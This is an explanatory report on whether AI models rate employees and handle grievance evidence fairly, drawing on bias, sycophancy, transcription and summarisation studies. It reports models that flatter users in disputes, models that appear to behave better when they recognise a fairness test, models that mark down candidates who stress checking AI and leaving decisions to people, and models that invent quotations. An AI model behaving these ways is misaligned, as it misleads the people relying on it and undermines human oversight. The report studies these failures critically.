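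These examples are therefore of little use to legislators considering a manager who drafts a review in ChatGPT. The argument about secrecy applies better, because a driver who has to answer an alert at least knows that a machine produced it, whereas Calder may not know that a model wrote part of her review. In *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), published by Senator Edward Markey's office, Jina John of the American Civil Liberties Union says that workers should have a right to know when and how employers use these tools. Her organization supports the federal bill, as does the Center for Democracy and Technology, where Scherer works. The bill would stop employers from relying on automated systems for decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and would let workers opt for a human manager.

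European unions want bargaining rights as well as information. The European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC (2025), which represents 45 million workers, asked members of the European Parliament to support a dedicated directive on AI and algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to direct and assess staff. Unions would negotiate with employers over how companies collect data and use AI. In a separate resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit*, ETUC demands that workers be able to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions that affect their jobs. Unions have an interest in such a law too, because they would gain influence from it.

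ETUC also fears that, without clear rules, liability could fall on the workers who operate AI systems, even though their employers chose to introduce them. The TUC describes a similar problem in social care, where social workers who use AI transcription remain legally accountable for the notes and so have to find the errors themselves. Citi and JPMorgan likewise hold managers responsible for text that a model drafted. A manager who has to review thirty drafts in a week might reasonably object that the bank holds them responsible without giving them enough time to check.

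Support for legislation extends beyond unions. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party, wrote the European Parliament report that called for a directive. Agence Europe reported that all the political groups on the employment committee backed a legal framework with human supervision of sensitive decisions, including promotions and redundancies. The European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management* records that the committee later adopted its recommendations by 41 votes to 6. The committee wanted human oversight of decisions that these systems "support" as well as those they take. That wording could apply much more widely than California's.

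### What they disagree about

Accuracy is the easiest point to test. A fair test would compare a model with managers like Innes, who have favourites and too little time, and would use the kind of material found in personnel files. Rilke and Sliwka's results suggest that a model does best when performance is measurable. Scherer expects problems when the task requires judging what is fair or relevant. Both could be right, because a model might assess Calder's claims figures better than Innes does and still accept a hostile colleague's account without question.

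The case for leaving findings to people also depends on whether human review works. If managers mostly approve what the software drafts, requiring a person to decide will change little, and employers would have to choose between trusting models more and keeping them away from these tasks. California's law carries the same risk because it relies on a person to corroborate the system's output. Oppenheimer Investigations Group expects an experienced investigator to correct a draft as they would a junior lawyer's work, but Schafer worries that the draft will influence the investigator first.

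Whether existing law is enough depends partly on the country. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said in a statement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office that there were "absolutely no restrictions" on employers' use of AI to discipline and fire people. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center making a similar claim, that there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Both overstate the case, since discrimination by an employer is illegal whatever tool it uses.

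Steffens makes a more careful argument. She accepts that federal employment law still applies, but says workers can't get the information they need to use it and enforcement is too slow. By her account, a typical worker's complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, which protects the right to organise, takes more than 400 days to become a formal charge. EAKL's *Artificial Intelligence already out of control in workplaces, MEPs warned* (2026) reports that ETUC's Giulio Romani told members of the European Parliament that the current framework is "insufficient" and that guidance won't fix it. Rhodes and Hornsey, by contrast, think unfair dismissal law already makes it risky for a British employer to let a model assess guilt. That law protects Calder only if she has worked there long enough to claim and can find out what the chair did.

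The last disagreement is moral. "Bosses should have souls," Gonzalez said in an earlier statement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An article in the business magazine Raconteur calls the performance review one of the few remaining chances for human connection at work, and calls automating it an abdication of leadership. Schafer says witnesses need to feel that another person is hearing them. Someone in Calder's position might prefer an accurate machine to a manager who resents her, because the person judging her is Innes, the subject of her grievance. Researchers can find out how many employees share that preference, but Gonzalez's objection would still apply even if the model made fewer mistakes than Innes.

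## Whether models rate and describe performance more fairly than managers

Apart from that moral objection, most of the argument over reviews depends on the factual question of whether a model is more likely than a manager like Innes to give two people who do equally good work the same score and a similar write-up. Rilke and Sliwka have the most direct evidence on scores, from three experiments with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025. There is less evidence on write-ups because most researchers who test models for bias study hiring.

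### Chief executives and job applicants

Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate how well the chief executive of each S&P 500 company had performed in 2024. The prompt contained a name, a company and a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). About 60 per cent of the executives received a 3 ("Meets Expectations"), and almost none received a 1 or 2. Managers' ratings of their own staff are usually distributed in much the same way.

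Nobody can prove how many chief executives deserved a two, so Rilke and Sliwka instead told the model to give a five to anyone in the best 20 per cent, a four to anyone in the next 20 per cent, and so on down to a one for the worst 20 per cent. By definition, each rating should then have gone to 100 of the 500 people. GPT-5-mini gave a one to one person (0.2 per cent) and a two to 17 people (3.4 per cent).

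Managers tend to spread their scores more when they compare people side by side, and the model did too. When it rated five executives at once, it still put only four out of 500 people (0.8 per cent) in the bottom fifth. The average score rose because the model added more high scores than low ones. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn to avoid low scores from human writing about leaders, which is mostly polite. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The task was also unusual because the prompt included no evidence about anyone's work. Innes's software would have Calder's file, but if the file held little more than two emails and a job title, the model would still have little evidence to use.

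For job applications, the researchers could set the right answer themselves by having GPT-5-mini write short applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality. A separate run of the model then rated them without knowing the level. On the ordinary scale, it mostly gave the worst applications a two or a three. Rating five at once reduced the average gap between the score and the intended quality from about 0.75 of a point to 0.51. When the model also had the percentage instruction, about a fifth of the applications received each score, as they should have. However, the same model wrote and marked the applications, so the test mainly shows that it can recognise what it considers a bad application. In one of the worst applications, the applicant admits to having "used Excel a bit", and few real underperformers would reveal their weaknesses so openly.

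Based on these results, Rilke and Sliwka recommend having models rate staff in batches. That could be unfair in a small team. If Innes manages five good claims handlers, a model that spreads them across the scale will give one of them a poor score because the others are also good. The order of the names may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank job, loan and medical cases in groups of four, and the models placed whoever came first on the list 0.11 positions higher on average. An employer that rates people in batches should at least shuffle the list and run it several times.

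### When the model has figures to work from

GPT-5-mini did much better with numbers. Rilke and Sliwka used data from a 2024 experiment in which workers on Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, typed out the text in hard-to-read images. Each worker did ten pages of ten images. A human supervisor saw the worker's score on one randomly chosen page, along with the average and spread of scores for all workers, and estimated the percentage the worker got right over all ten pages. The model received the same information and did the same task.

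One page is a shaky guide to ten. Ten images is a small sample, and the time limit varied from 17 to 25 seconds a page, so a worker with seven right may be good or may have had an easy page. The best estimate lies somewhere between the page score and the average for everyone. Bayesian updating gives the position:

estimate = average + k × (page score − average)

k = V ÷ (V + N)

Here V is the variance in workers' true performance, a measure of how much they really differ, and N is the variance due to luck on a single page. The value of k ranges from 0, when the page score is all luck and everyone should get the average, to 1, when luck plays no part and the page score is the best estimate.

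The average worker got 42.5 per cent right. A worker who got three of the ten images on a page right scored 30 per cent on that page. With k at 0.525, the estimate for that worker is 42.5 + 0.525 × (30 − 42.5), or about 36 per cent. The value 0.525 comes from the model's ratings, which closely fit the line 20.2 + 0.525 × page score. This is the same formula rearranged, since 42.5 × (1 − 0.525) is 20.2. Rilke and Sliwka calculated the benchmark separately, from how page scores predicted the workers' true results, and the model's ratings followed it with hardly any scatter.

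Some of the human supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, and others did not. The table shows what Rilke and Sliwka's regression lines predict for two workers.

| Rater | Worker with 3 of 10 right | Worker with 7 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| Average human, no bonus at stake | 35 | 58 |
| Average human, rating sets the bonus | 45 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini, with or without a bonus | 36 | 57 |

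The bonus led supervisors to rate almost ten points higher, enough to lift the weaker worker's rating above the true average of 42.5. That increase was worth about 19 cents to the worker, whereas Innes decides much larger sums for people he sees every day.

With no bonus at stake, supervisors' ratings were on average about as accurate as the model's. But individual supervisors gave very different ratings to workers with the same page score, so the model's typical error was still 8.9 points smaller. With a bonus, it was 12.6 points smaller. Most of the model's advantage came from consistency. A spreadsheet containing the formula would have been just as consistent, so the experiment supports a simple scoring rule at least as strongly as a language model. The wording of the scale also still mattered. Given the same figures and the "Meets Expectations" scale, GPT-5-mini put 56.5 per cent of the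 workers in the middle of the scale.

The formula also relies on Calder's claims being a random sample, which they aren't if the insurer sends her the complicated ones. In that case, her low closing rate won't even out over a year as bad luck would, and pulling it towards the team average corrects only part of the error. To correct the rest, someone has to give the model information about the kind of claims she gets.

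### What ChatGPT wrote about men and women in 2023

Managers who choose the score themselves but write the review with a chatbot need to know about bias in the text. An early, much-cited test is *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* (2023) from Textio, which sells software for workplace writing. A Textio employee asked ChatGPT for feedback on people described only by a job and a trait, such as a bubbly receptionist. ChatGPT wrote about every kindergarten teacher and nine out of ten nurses as women.

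The tester then tried 150 prompts that stated the employee's gender, in sets that differed only in the pronoun. More than 80 per cent of the results were substantially the same. But feedback on women was about 15 per cent longer, and the extra words were mostly criticism. An engineer who "stops at nothing to hit his goals" got only praise, while the woman in the matching prompt also got some criticism. Textio concedes that contrasts like this were "not too common".

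One person wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and the article reports no statistical test. It concludes that good feedback needs specialised data, which suits a company that sells a specialised product. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is also long out of date, so the result is most useful as a guide to what to look for in newer models.

Managers are not neutral either. In Textio's own analysis of feedback given to more than 25,000 people, men were more likely to be called ambitious and confident, and women collaborative, helpful and opinionated. A model trained on such reviews could repeat this pattern without making it worse. Lauren Hicks, the employers' lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that software trained on a company's past reviews may reproduce their bias more consistently than a person would. An employee can sometimes escape a biased manager by changing teams, but that won't help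 if every team uses the same biased tool.

### Names, gender and race in newer models

In recent tests, the closest thing to a performance review is a letter of recommendation. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts about applicants for orthopaedic surgery training. The prompts in each pair were identical except that the applicant was Hannah in one and Eric in the other. The letters were about the same length, 310 words for Hannah and 304 for Eric, and equally warm. They also used similar amounts of "agentic" language, words such as "leader" and "confident" that writers have tended to reserve for men.

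The researchers did report that Hannah's letters had more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. When they repeated the test with an applicant called Alex and changed only the pronouns, those differences disappeared, and the women's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable". They conclude that the letters differ systematically between men and women, but the results are too weak to support that. They compared thirty measures in each round, not counting words that mark gender. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone should produce about three positive results over the two rounds. They found four, none of which appeared in both rounds. With only thirty pairs, though, the study could have missed a small bias.

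*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports a similar result for German résumés. Those that models wrote for men and women showed no broad difference in agentic words or in "communal" words about warmth and cooperation.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, this time of summaries. It collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four older models, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a different race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one judging how well the candidate suited the job. The facts stayed mostly stable, and the average tone hardly changed. The judging sentence varied with the name, mainly in a small number of extreme cases, and no group was consistently judged more harshly. An employer that compared averages for men and women would therefore see little difference, even though a particular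 employee could still get a less positive summary because of her name.

Two models from the same year can also behave differently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had models summarise both. Care records are closer to a personnel file than a résumé is, because staff write them over time about somebody else. The summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences, but those by Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's. An employer therefore can't infer much about one product from a clean result for another.

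Recent evidence on whether names affect the scores models give is fairly reassuring. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a reliable difference after they allowed for the number of comparisons. Black applicants scored 0.047 of a point higher than White ones on a five-point scale, a gap that chance could explain. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that only one favoured White-sounding names. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes research in which models rated women and people of colour above White men with the same résumés and interview transcripts. An employer that checks only for bias against women and minorities could miss a bias in their favour.

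Some of the good behaviour may occur because models detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, 89 per cent of the answers described a fairness or bias test. The researchers therefore also mixed stronger and weaker applications to hide the comparison. Only 2 per cent of answers then gave that explanation, and the hiring rankings still showed no reliable racial gap.

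A model's memory of past outcomes could bring bias back. According to Tech Brew, researchers gave models a few past hiring outcomes and found that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted ethnic groups into different kinds of job more strongly than older models did. A review tool that stores how earlier employees turned out has the same kind of information. The name studies would miss this problem because their prompts include no past outcomes.

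### Age, disability and leave

There is much less evidence on these, and little of it concerns reviews. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, in twelve languages, how far they agreed with opposing statements about work. It reports that all ten preferred female managers and nine leaned towards older workers. But on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), GPT-5.2 averaged −2.00 for the claim that male managers are more effective and about −1 for the claim that female managers are. It rejected both claims, the one favouring men more firmly, and eight of the other nine models did much the same. GPT-5.2 also rejected the claims favouring older and younger workers.

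All ten models leaned towards the view that people with a gap in employment perform as well as others, which is the closest the study comes to covering employees who take leave. A model that gives the approved answer to a survey question might still write "had limited impact this year" about someone who spent half the year on maternity leave. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* gives some reason to check, because it cites an older résumé test of ChatGPT-3.5 that found discrimination by pregnancy status, though no gender or racial bias.

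For disability, the most useful evidence comes from schools. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o and three other older models comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. Some prompts included a line such as "The student has a learning disability designation." For the same essays, students labelled by race, language or disability often got more praise and less substantive criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

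A review like that would be pleasant to read, but it would hurt the employee's career because she wouldn't learn what was keeping her from a promotion. Innes could leave Calder's disability out of the prompt, but if she closes fewer claims because of it, the model would treat the lower number as poor work. He would have to adjust her targets himself before asking for a draft.

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 2,820 hiring scenarios. Harms such as tokenism, which means treating a candidate as a symbol of diversity, rose sharply for disabled people who were also disadvantaged by gender or caste. Testing one characteristic at a time would have missed this increase.

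### Confident writing and polished self-reviews

Calder may also write a self-assessment. If a model summarises or scores it, her writing style could affect her rating. The best evidence on this comes from academic peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 papers twice, once in a confident style and once in a hedged style with many phrases like "appears to". They instructed the model to keep the scientific content the same. Six other models then reviewed the rewritten papers.

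All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. The effect was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40 per cent of papers, the hedged version higher for 6 per cent, and the two equally for the rest. For 21 per cent of the papers, only the confident version would have been accepted. Rewriting papers to sound more or less like a native English speaker's had a much smaller effect.

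The direction of this result probably carries over to self-reviews, but the size may not. The hedged papers had about 14 hedges per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals. At the higher rate, a 500-word self-review would contain seven hedges, which a modest person could easily write. Self-reviews also tend to contain less evidence than scientific papers, so a model has less to weigh against the tone. But a model with access to Calder's records could check what she wrote, and a hedge can be informative, since "I think I helped" may be accurate. The average difference was small even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

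Hedging could also put women at a disadvantage even when the model doesn't know anyone's gender. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) cites research finding that women hedge more than men and more often write "we" instead of "I". Van Koevering and Field rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in both styles and gave them to four older models. Requests in the style more common among women tended to produce plainer and less formal drafts, while adding a man's or woman's name made no difference. Plainer drafts are not necessarily worse, and the drafts didn't differ in how confident they sounded. Nobody in either study rated an employee, so the link to women's performance scores is still a guess.

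Employees could defend themselves by having a chatbot polish their self-reviews. That would remove the hedges, which seem to account for most of the lost score. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to confident papers, all three models they tried gave lower scores, while adding emphatic words to hedged papers didn't reliably raise scores. They also cite earlier work showing that models can favour text written by models in their own family, so an employee who polishes with the same model that does the scoring might gain an edge. Once most people polish, their self-reviews will sound alike, and Innes will learn less from each one. Polishing can also change the facts, and Calder would be putting her name to something untrue if "helped with the flood claims" became "led the flood response".

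What an employee writes about AI could also affect how a model rates her. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI while keeping the qualifications the same. Models consistently marked down candidates who stressed checking AI's work and leaving decisions to people. Claude 4.5 Sonnet favored candidates who used AI without strong opinions about it over these candidates by 72 percentage points. The models had to choose between otherwise identical candidates, and real differences in qualifications mattered more. Still, a model might score an employee lower for writing that she double-checks everything the chatbot produces, even though that is good practice.

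### Vague praise and invented examples

Textio's most practical finding was that the feedback was generic and had no examples, because the prompts didn't include any. Newer models write better, but they still can't accurately describe what an employee did unless someone supplies that information. A manager who types two lines and asks for a full review will get either vague sentences or made-up detail.

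Vague praise in a review can undermine a dismissal years later. Suppose that Innes lets a chatbot write that Calder "consistently delivers high-quality work" three years running, and the company then dismisses her for poor performance. Her lawyer will show the tribunal all three reviews as evidence from the company's own file that nobody had warned her of a problem. Explaining that a chatbot wrote them and that he didn't mean much by them would not make Innes a more credible witness. Because models tend to avoid giving low scores, they make such a file more likely.

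In a promotion round, vague praise hurts the people who did something unusual. If Calder rescued a difficult claim and her colleague had an ordinary year, but both reviews praise "strong ownership and collaboration", the panel can't tell from the reviews who did more. It will probably rely on the score, or on which manager argues harder.

Invented examples are worse. A draft might say Calder missed a deadline in May when she didn't. If she notices the error, she can disprove it from the claims system, but the review's true criticisms then look doubtful too. If she doesn't, it may come up later, when neither she nor Innes can remember what happened. A flattering invention can also do harm if it gets Calder the promotion over a better-qualified colleague.

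### A study that would settle the question

None of these experiments followed real employees through real reviews, but a large insurer could run one that did. It would randomly assign managers to write reviews unaided, to edit a model's draft, or to write their own review from evidence a model had gathered, as Dellarocas proposes. Experienced claims handlers would re-check a random sample of each employee's work without knowing whose it was, and grade it, allowing for its difficulty. The researchers could then see which group's ratings came closest to those grades, and whether the errors fell more heavily on women, older staff, disabled staff or people back from leave.

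They would also need to keep every prompt, draft and final review to tell the model's errors from the manager's and count the invented examples. Tracking promotions, grievances and dismissals for two or three years would show whether the reviews proved sound when people relied on them.

If ratings typically vary by about 0.8 of a point around the average, the study would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to detect a gap of 0.05 of a point, and more if managers differ a lot in how strictly they mark. Few employers have that many claims handlers. An employer could also run copies of real files through the tool with only the name, age, disability or leave record changed. This test needs far fewer files because it compares each one with its own copy.

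Claims handling suits this design because someone can check afterwards whether a claim was settled correctly. People re-checking a manager's or designer's work would have to judge it subjectively, so the study could show only whether the model's ratings matched their judgements.

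## Whether models can handle evidence in grievances and investigations

A harassment investigation depends on people's memories and on how somebody else writes them down. Nobody can re-check what two colleagues said at a party the way an experienced handler can re-check a settled claim. Suppose that in February Leanne Fisk, who sits near Calder, complains about Graham Tully, a senior claims handler. She says he has commented on her body since September, put his hand on her lower back at the Christmas party, and stopped passing her the better claims after she told him to leave her alone. Tully denies all of it. Innes, who manages them both, gets on well with Tully and thinks Fisk is bitter about a promotion she missed in November.

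A model could help at every stage of this case. Researchers have measured the mistakes it is likely to make, but mostly on other material, such as news stories, scientific papers and disputes from online forums.

### The complaint and the scope

Fisk sends her complaint to Innes. Before passing it to personnel, he asks a chatbot how to handle "a team member who's making accusations after being passed over". His question gives the model his opinion of her but nothing from Fisk to weigh against it.

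In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 2,000 forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51 per cent of the writers that they were not at fault. Those models are out of date, but Klem and Peters found that newer ones still tell both sides in many disputes that they are not at fault.

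The same researchers then measured how sycophantic replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute and an AI reply to it. In another, 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got the sycophantic version rated the user's side as more in the right, by 62 per cent in the first experiment and 25 per cent in the second. They were also 28 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, yet participants rated their quality about 9 per cent higher. Innes would probably come away surer of his theory about Fisk and pleased with the advice. However, none of the participants was handling somebody else's complaint, so the size of the effect on a manager is unknown.

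A vendor's sycophancy score may not cover this situation. *SyPS* (2026) warns that tests with a single neutral prompt can understate the problem, because real users reveal what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 taxonomy, counts it as sycophancy when a model agrees with a one-sided story about an absent third party, as Fisk is here. But it excludes text that a model writes on the user's behalf. A reply that disparages Fisk would therefore count if Innes had asked for advice, but not if he had asked for an email to personnel in his own name, and drafting emails is a common use of chatbots.

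Developers may not be able to train this out by collecting better ratings from users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed SmolLM3, an open model, through its training. In replies to open requests for advice, the model validated the user 18.9 per cent of the time just before it was trained on example conversations and 80.9 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on preferences between answers, which is usually blamed, then lowered the figure slightly, to 75.6 per cent. The model accepted the user's framing more than 80 per cent of the time at every stage. SmolLM3 is much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Copilot, which may have picked up the habit differently.

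Personnel appoints Joan Pryce, a manager from another department, to investigate. She asks a model to list the allegations in Fisk's four-page complaint. If the prompt calls it "the harassment complaint", the model may list the comments and the hand on the back but leave out the lost work because it sounds like a quarrel about workload. Then nobody asks Tully how he shares out claims, and nobody pulls the allocation records, which may be the best documents in the case. Pryce can easily catch the omission by sending the list to Fisk and asking what is missing.

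### Interviews and transcripts

Four people attend Fisk's interview: Pryce, a note-taker, Fisk and her union representative. Software records it and produces a transcript with a name beside each remark.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of invented speech, tested OpenAI's transcription system, Whisper, on thousands of short recordings. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 per cent of those inventions were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence. The rate is a poor guide to products bought today. But inventions were more common where speakers left long silences, which still matters because someone describing harassment may well pause for a long time.

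Transcripts that merge speakers are probably the more common danger. Working out who spoke when is a separate task called diarization. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues tested five systems on nearly 200 hours of audio in several languages. The best had an error rate of 11.2 per cent, or almost seven minutes in an hour of speech. Most errors were missed speech, and the next most common was speech credited to the wrong person. The systems did worse on recordings with many speakers.

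Suppose the union representative says, "So he only touched you the once," and the transcript attributes the line to Fisk. She had told Pryce earlier that it happened twice. Anyone who reads the transcript later will think the witness changed her story within ten minutes. A word-for-word accuracy score would not reveal the error, because every word is right.

According to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026), Australia's Fair Work Commission lets parties in its cases use AI to transcribe a witness's voice for a statement, but the witness must confirm that the statement reflects their own knowledge and words. This is a sensible rule, and Pryce could follow it by having Fisk correct and sign the transcript while she still remembers the conversation. Pryce would also need to keep the recording, in case Fisk's account differs from the note-taker's.

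### The chronology and the summaries

By April, Pryce has six transcripts, a couple of hundred messages and the allocation records. She asks a model for a timeline. The order of events matters because Fisk's third allegation fails if Tully cut her work before she objected. But witnesses rarely give dates. They say "around when the heating broke" or "the week after the party". If the model turns these into 8 January and 22 December, the timeline hides the witnesses' uncertainty. Pryce should ask the model to include the witness's own words beside every date.

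Models' summaries tend to state claims more broadly than the source does. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people, and asking for accuracy did not eliminate the problem. Scientists hedge more carefully than claims handlers do, but it is easy to imagine a similar error in a workplace investigation. A witness might say that Tully "made a comment to me once, last summer", and the summary might read "Tully makes comments to female colleagues". The summary would turn one reported comment into a pattern of behaviour, for which he could be dismissed.

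Models can also make the opposite mistake. Rickman found that Google's Gemma played down women's needs when it summarised care records, so an investigator can't assume that errors will favour either the complainant or the accused.

Invented quotations are easier to catch than omissions. When the BBC (2025) asked four AI assistants questions about the news and gave them access to its website, 13 per cent of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or not in the article. That rate may not apply here, because the assistants have changed since then and searching the web differs from reading an attached transcript. Pryce can search the transcripts for each quotation in a minute or two, or have ordinary software do it. But searching for the quotations won't reveal what the summary left out. If Calder said she saw Tully standing close to Fisk at the party "but everyone was, it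 was packed", and the summary stops at "close to Fisk", the quotation will still match the transcript.

### Deciding whom to believe

Fisk and Tully contradict each other about the party, and nobody else saw his hand. An investigator might be tempted to give a model both transcripts and ask who is lying.

Software detects lies better than chance, but not by enough to rely on. In a 2025 study, *When lies are mostly truthful*, people wrote a true account of something that had happened to them and then rewrote it with some lies worked in. A model trained for the task told the two kinds of statement apart with 64 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. About two-thirds of a typical deceptive statement was true. If Tully were lying, he would probably do it the same way, describing the room, the music and the people at the bar accurately and adding one false sentence. *A persistent accuracy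 ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) describes the limit on such systems as lasting.

A tool with 64 per cent accuracy that judged four witnesses independently would get all four right about one time in six (0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17). An employer that dismissed Tully on that basis would struggle to show that it had reasonable grounds.

Human judgement is no more accurate. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that people told truth from lies correctly 54 per cent of the time. This weakens the argument, made by some investigators, that only a person can read a witness's face. A stronger reason for holding the interview is that Pryce can ask follow-up questions. She can ask Tully where he stood, who was beside him and why his allocations to Fisk fell in January, then compare his answers with the seating plan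 and the records. A model can help with that comparison, and Pryce can check its work because the passages it compares are on paper.

Writing style can mislead models when they assess evidence. If the preference for confident prose that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found extends to testimony, a model would favour Tully's flat denial over Fisk's "I think it was about ten o'clock, but I'm not sure", even though an honest witness may well sound unsure.

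### Findings on thin evidence

Pryce may have to write that she could not establish what happened at the party. Acas expects an investigator to report such gaps. A model asked "Did Tully touch Fisk?" is poorly suited to this because of the bias towards guessing that Kalai and colleagues described. It can easily produce fluent paragraphs upholding or rejecting the allegation from the same two contradictory accounts.

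This gets worse when the evidence arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave fifteen models the same tasks either in one complete message or spread over several. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the information was spread out. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, commit to an answer early, and then fail to recover when later messages proved them wrong. The study used tasks such as coding and maths, and models from early 2025, but the evidence in a workplace inquiry always arrives in pieces. If Pryce has kept one long chat going since Fisk's interview, the model will have written several pages based on Fisk's account before it receives Tully's. It is safer to start a new chat with the whole file. Software that builds the report as each interview comes in, as SpeakUp's does, could have the same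 weakness, and buyers should ask the vendor how it tested for this.

Pryce could also use Klem and Peters's paired test by submitting the file twice, introduced once as Fisk's case and once as Tully's. If the draft finding changes with the introduction, she should discard both drafts. If it stays the same, she has ruled out one kind of error, but the model may still be wrong about the party.

### Why real mistakes seldom become public

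Well-documented cases of a model's mistake changing the result of a workplace investigation are hard to find. The closest examples come from public bodies that had to explain their actions.

In 2024 the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, an Australian privacy regulator, published an investigation into a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT on a court report. Child protection had information that a father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. The report presented the doll as a sign that the parents provided age-appropriate toys, reversing its significance. A model summarising Fisk's file could likewise describe Tully's messages as "friendly and supportive" if it missed why she had attached them.

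The other example is of invented evidence. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that Microsoft's Copilot was the source of a false item in an intelligence report, a reference to a match that had never taken place. The force had used the report in the run-up to a ban on an Israeli club's supporters at a later match in Birmingham. He had previously told MPs that the force didn't use AI, apparently without knowing that it did. An employer's head of personnel could easily be unaware of the same thing.

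Both errors came out because outsiders had the power to demand answers. A private employer usually keeps its investigation report confidential, for good reasons such as protecting witnesses. Many disputes then settle, often on terms that stop either side from talking. Even when a case reaches a tribunal, a false date looks like ordinary carelessness unless somebody asks how the investigator wrote the report. Fisk and Tully have little reason to ask if nobody told them software was involved. The shortage of public cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often mistakes happen.

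Australia may soon supply more information. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a Fair Work Commission case, including an employer, has had to disclose that use and check the document, under guidance announced in the Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). It is less clear whether this duty covers an investigation report that an employer wrote months before any case began.

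### Complaints that employees write with AI

Fisk may have used a model as well. Her complaint might have been a page long if she had written it herself, but ChatGPT could turn it into nine pages with headings, case names and a demand for compensation.

Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a poll of 200 HR professionals in the UK, in which 60 per cent suspected AI in at least one grievance. Some 52 per cent said such grievances were harder to resolve, citing legalistic language and a lack of personal context. A third had also seen a tribunal claim or other litigation that they believed an employee had prepared with AI. The law firm opens by claiming that 60 per cent of businesses have handled AI-generated grievances, which overstates the result because respondents only suspected AI use. A respondent at a large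 employer that receives dozens of grievances a year would also need to suspect only one to be counted. With 200 respondents, the figures could be off by about seven percentage points either way through chance alone.

A year later, employers across Europe had the same impression. LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), which the site files under sponsored posts, reports that 74 per cent of employers in a survey said employees were using AI more to prepare complaints, grievances or legal claims. The figure comes from the annual European survey by Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers. Nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders responded in August and September, and 51 per cent of them held top executive posts. Executives at that level seldom read grievances, so many were presumably passing on what colleagues had told them.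 The result shows how many employers noticed an increase, but not how large it was. According to LawFuel, 94 per cent of respondents were also using AI in their own HR or employment-law work.

Gallagher, a US insurance and consulting firm, surveyed 501 UK employers. Among those with more disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination, 33 per cent named AI-drafted complaints as a contributing factor. The Scottish Legal News story about the survey overstates this in its first paragraph, calling them "a significant cause". It also cites 537,000 open tribunal claims as further evidence, but 467,000 of them are multiple claims, in which groups of workers bring linked cases, often against the same employer. Individual workers drafting complaints with a chatbot are a poor explanation for those claims.

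All three organisations sell advice or services to worried employers. None of them asked employees whether they used AI and what for.

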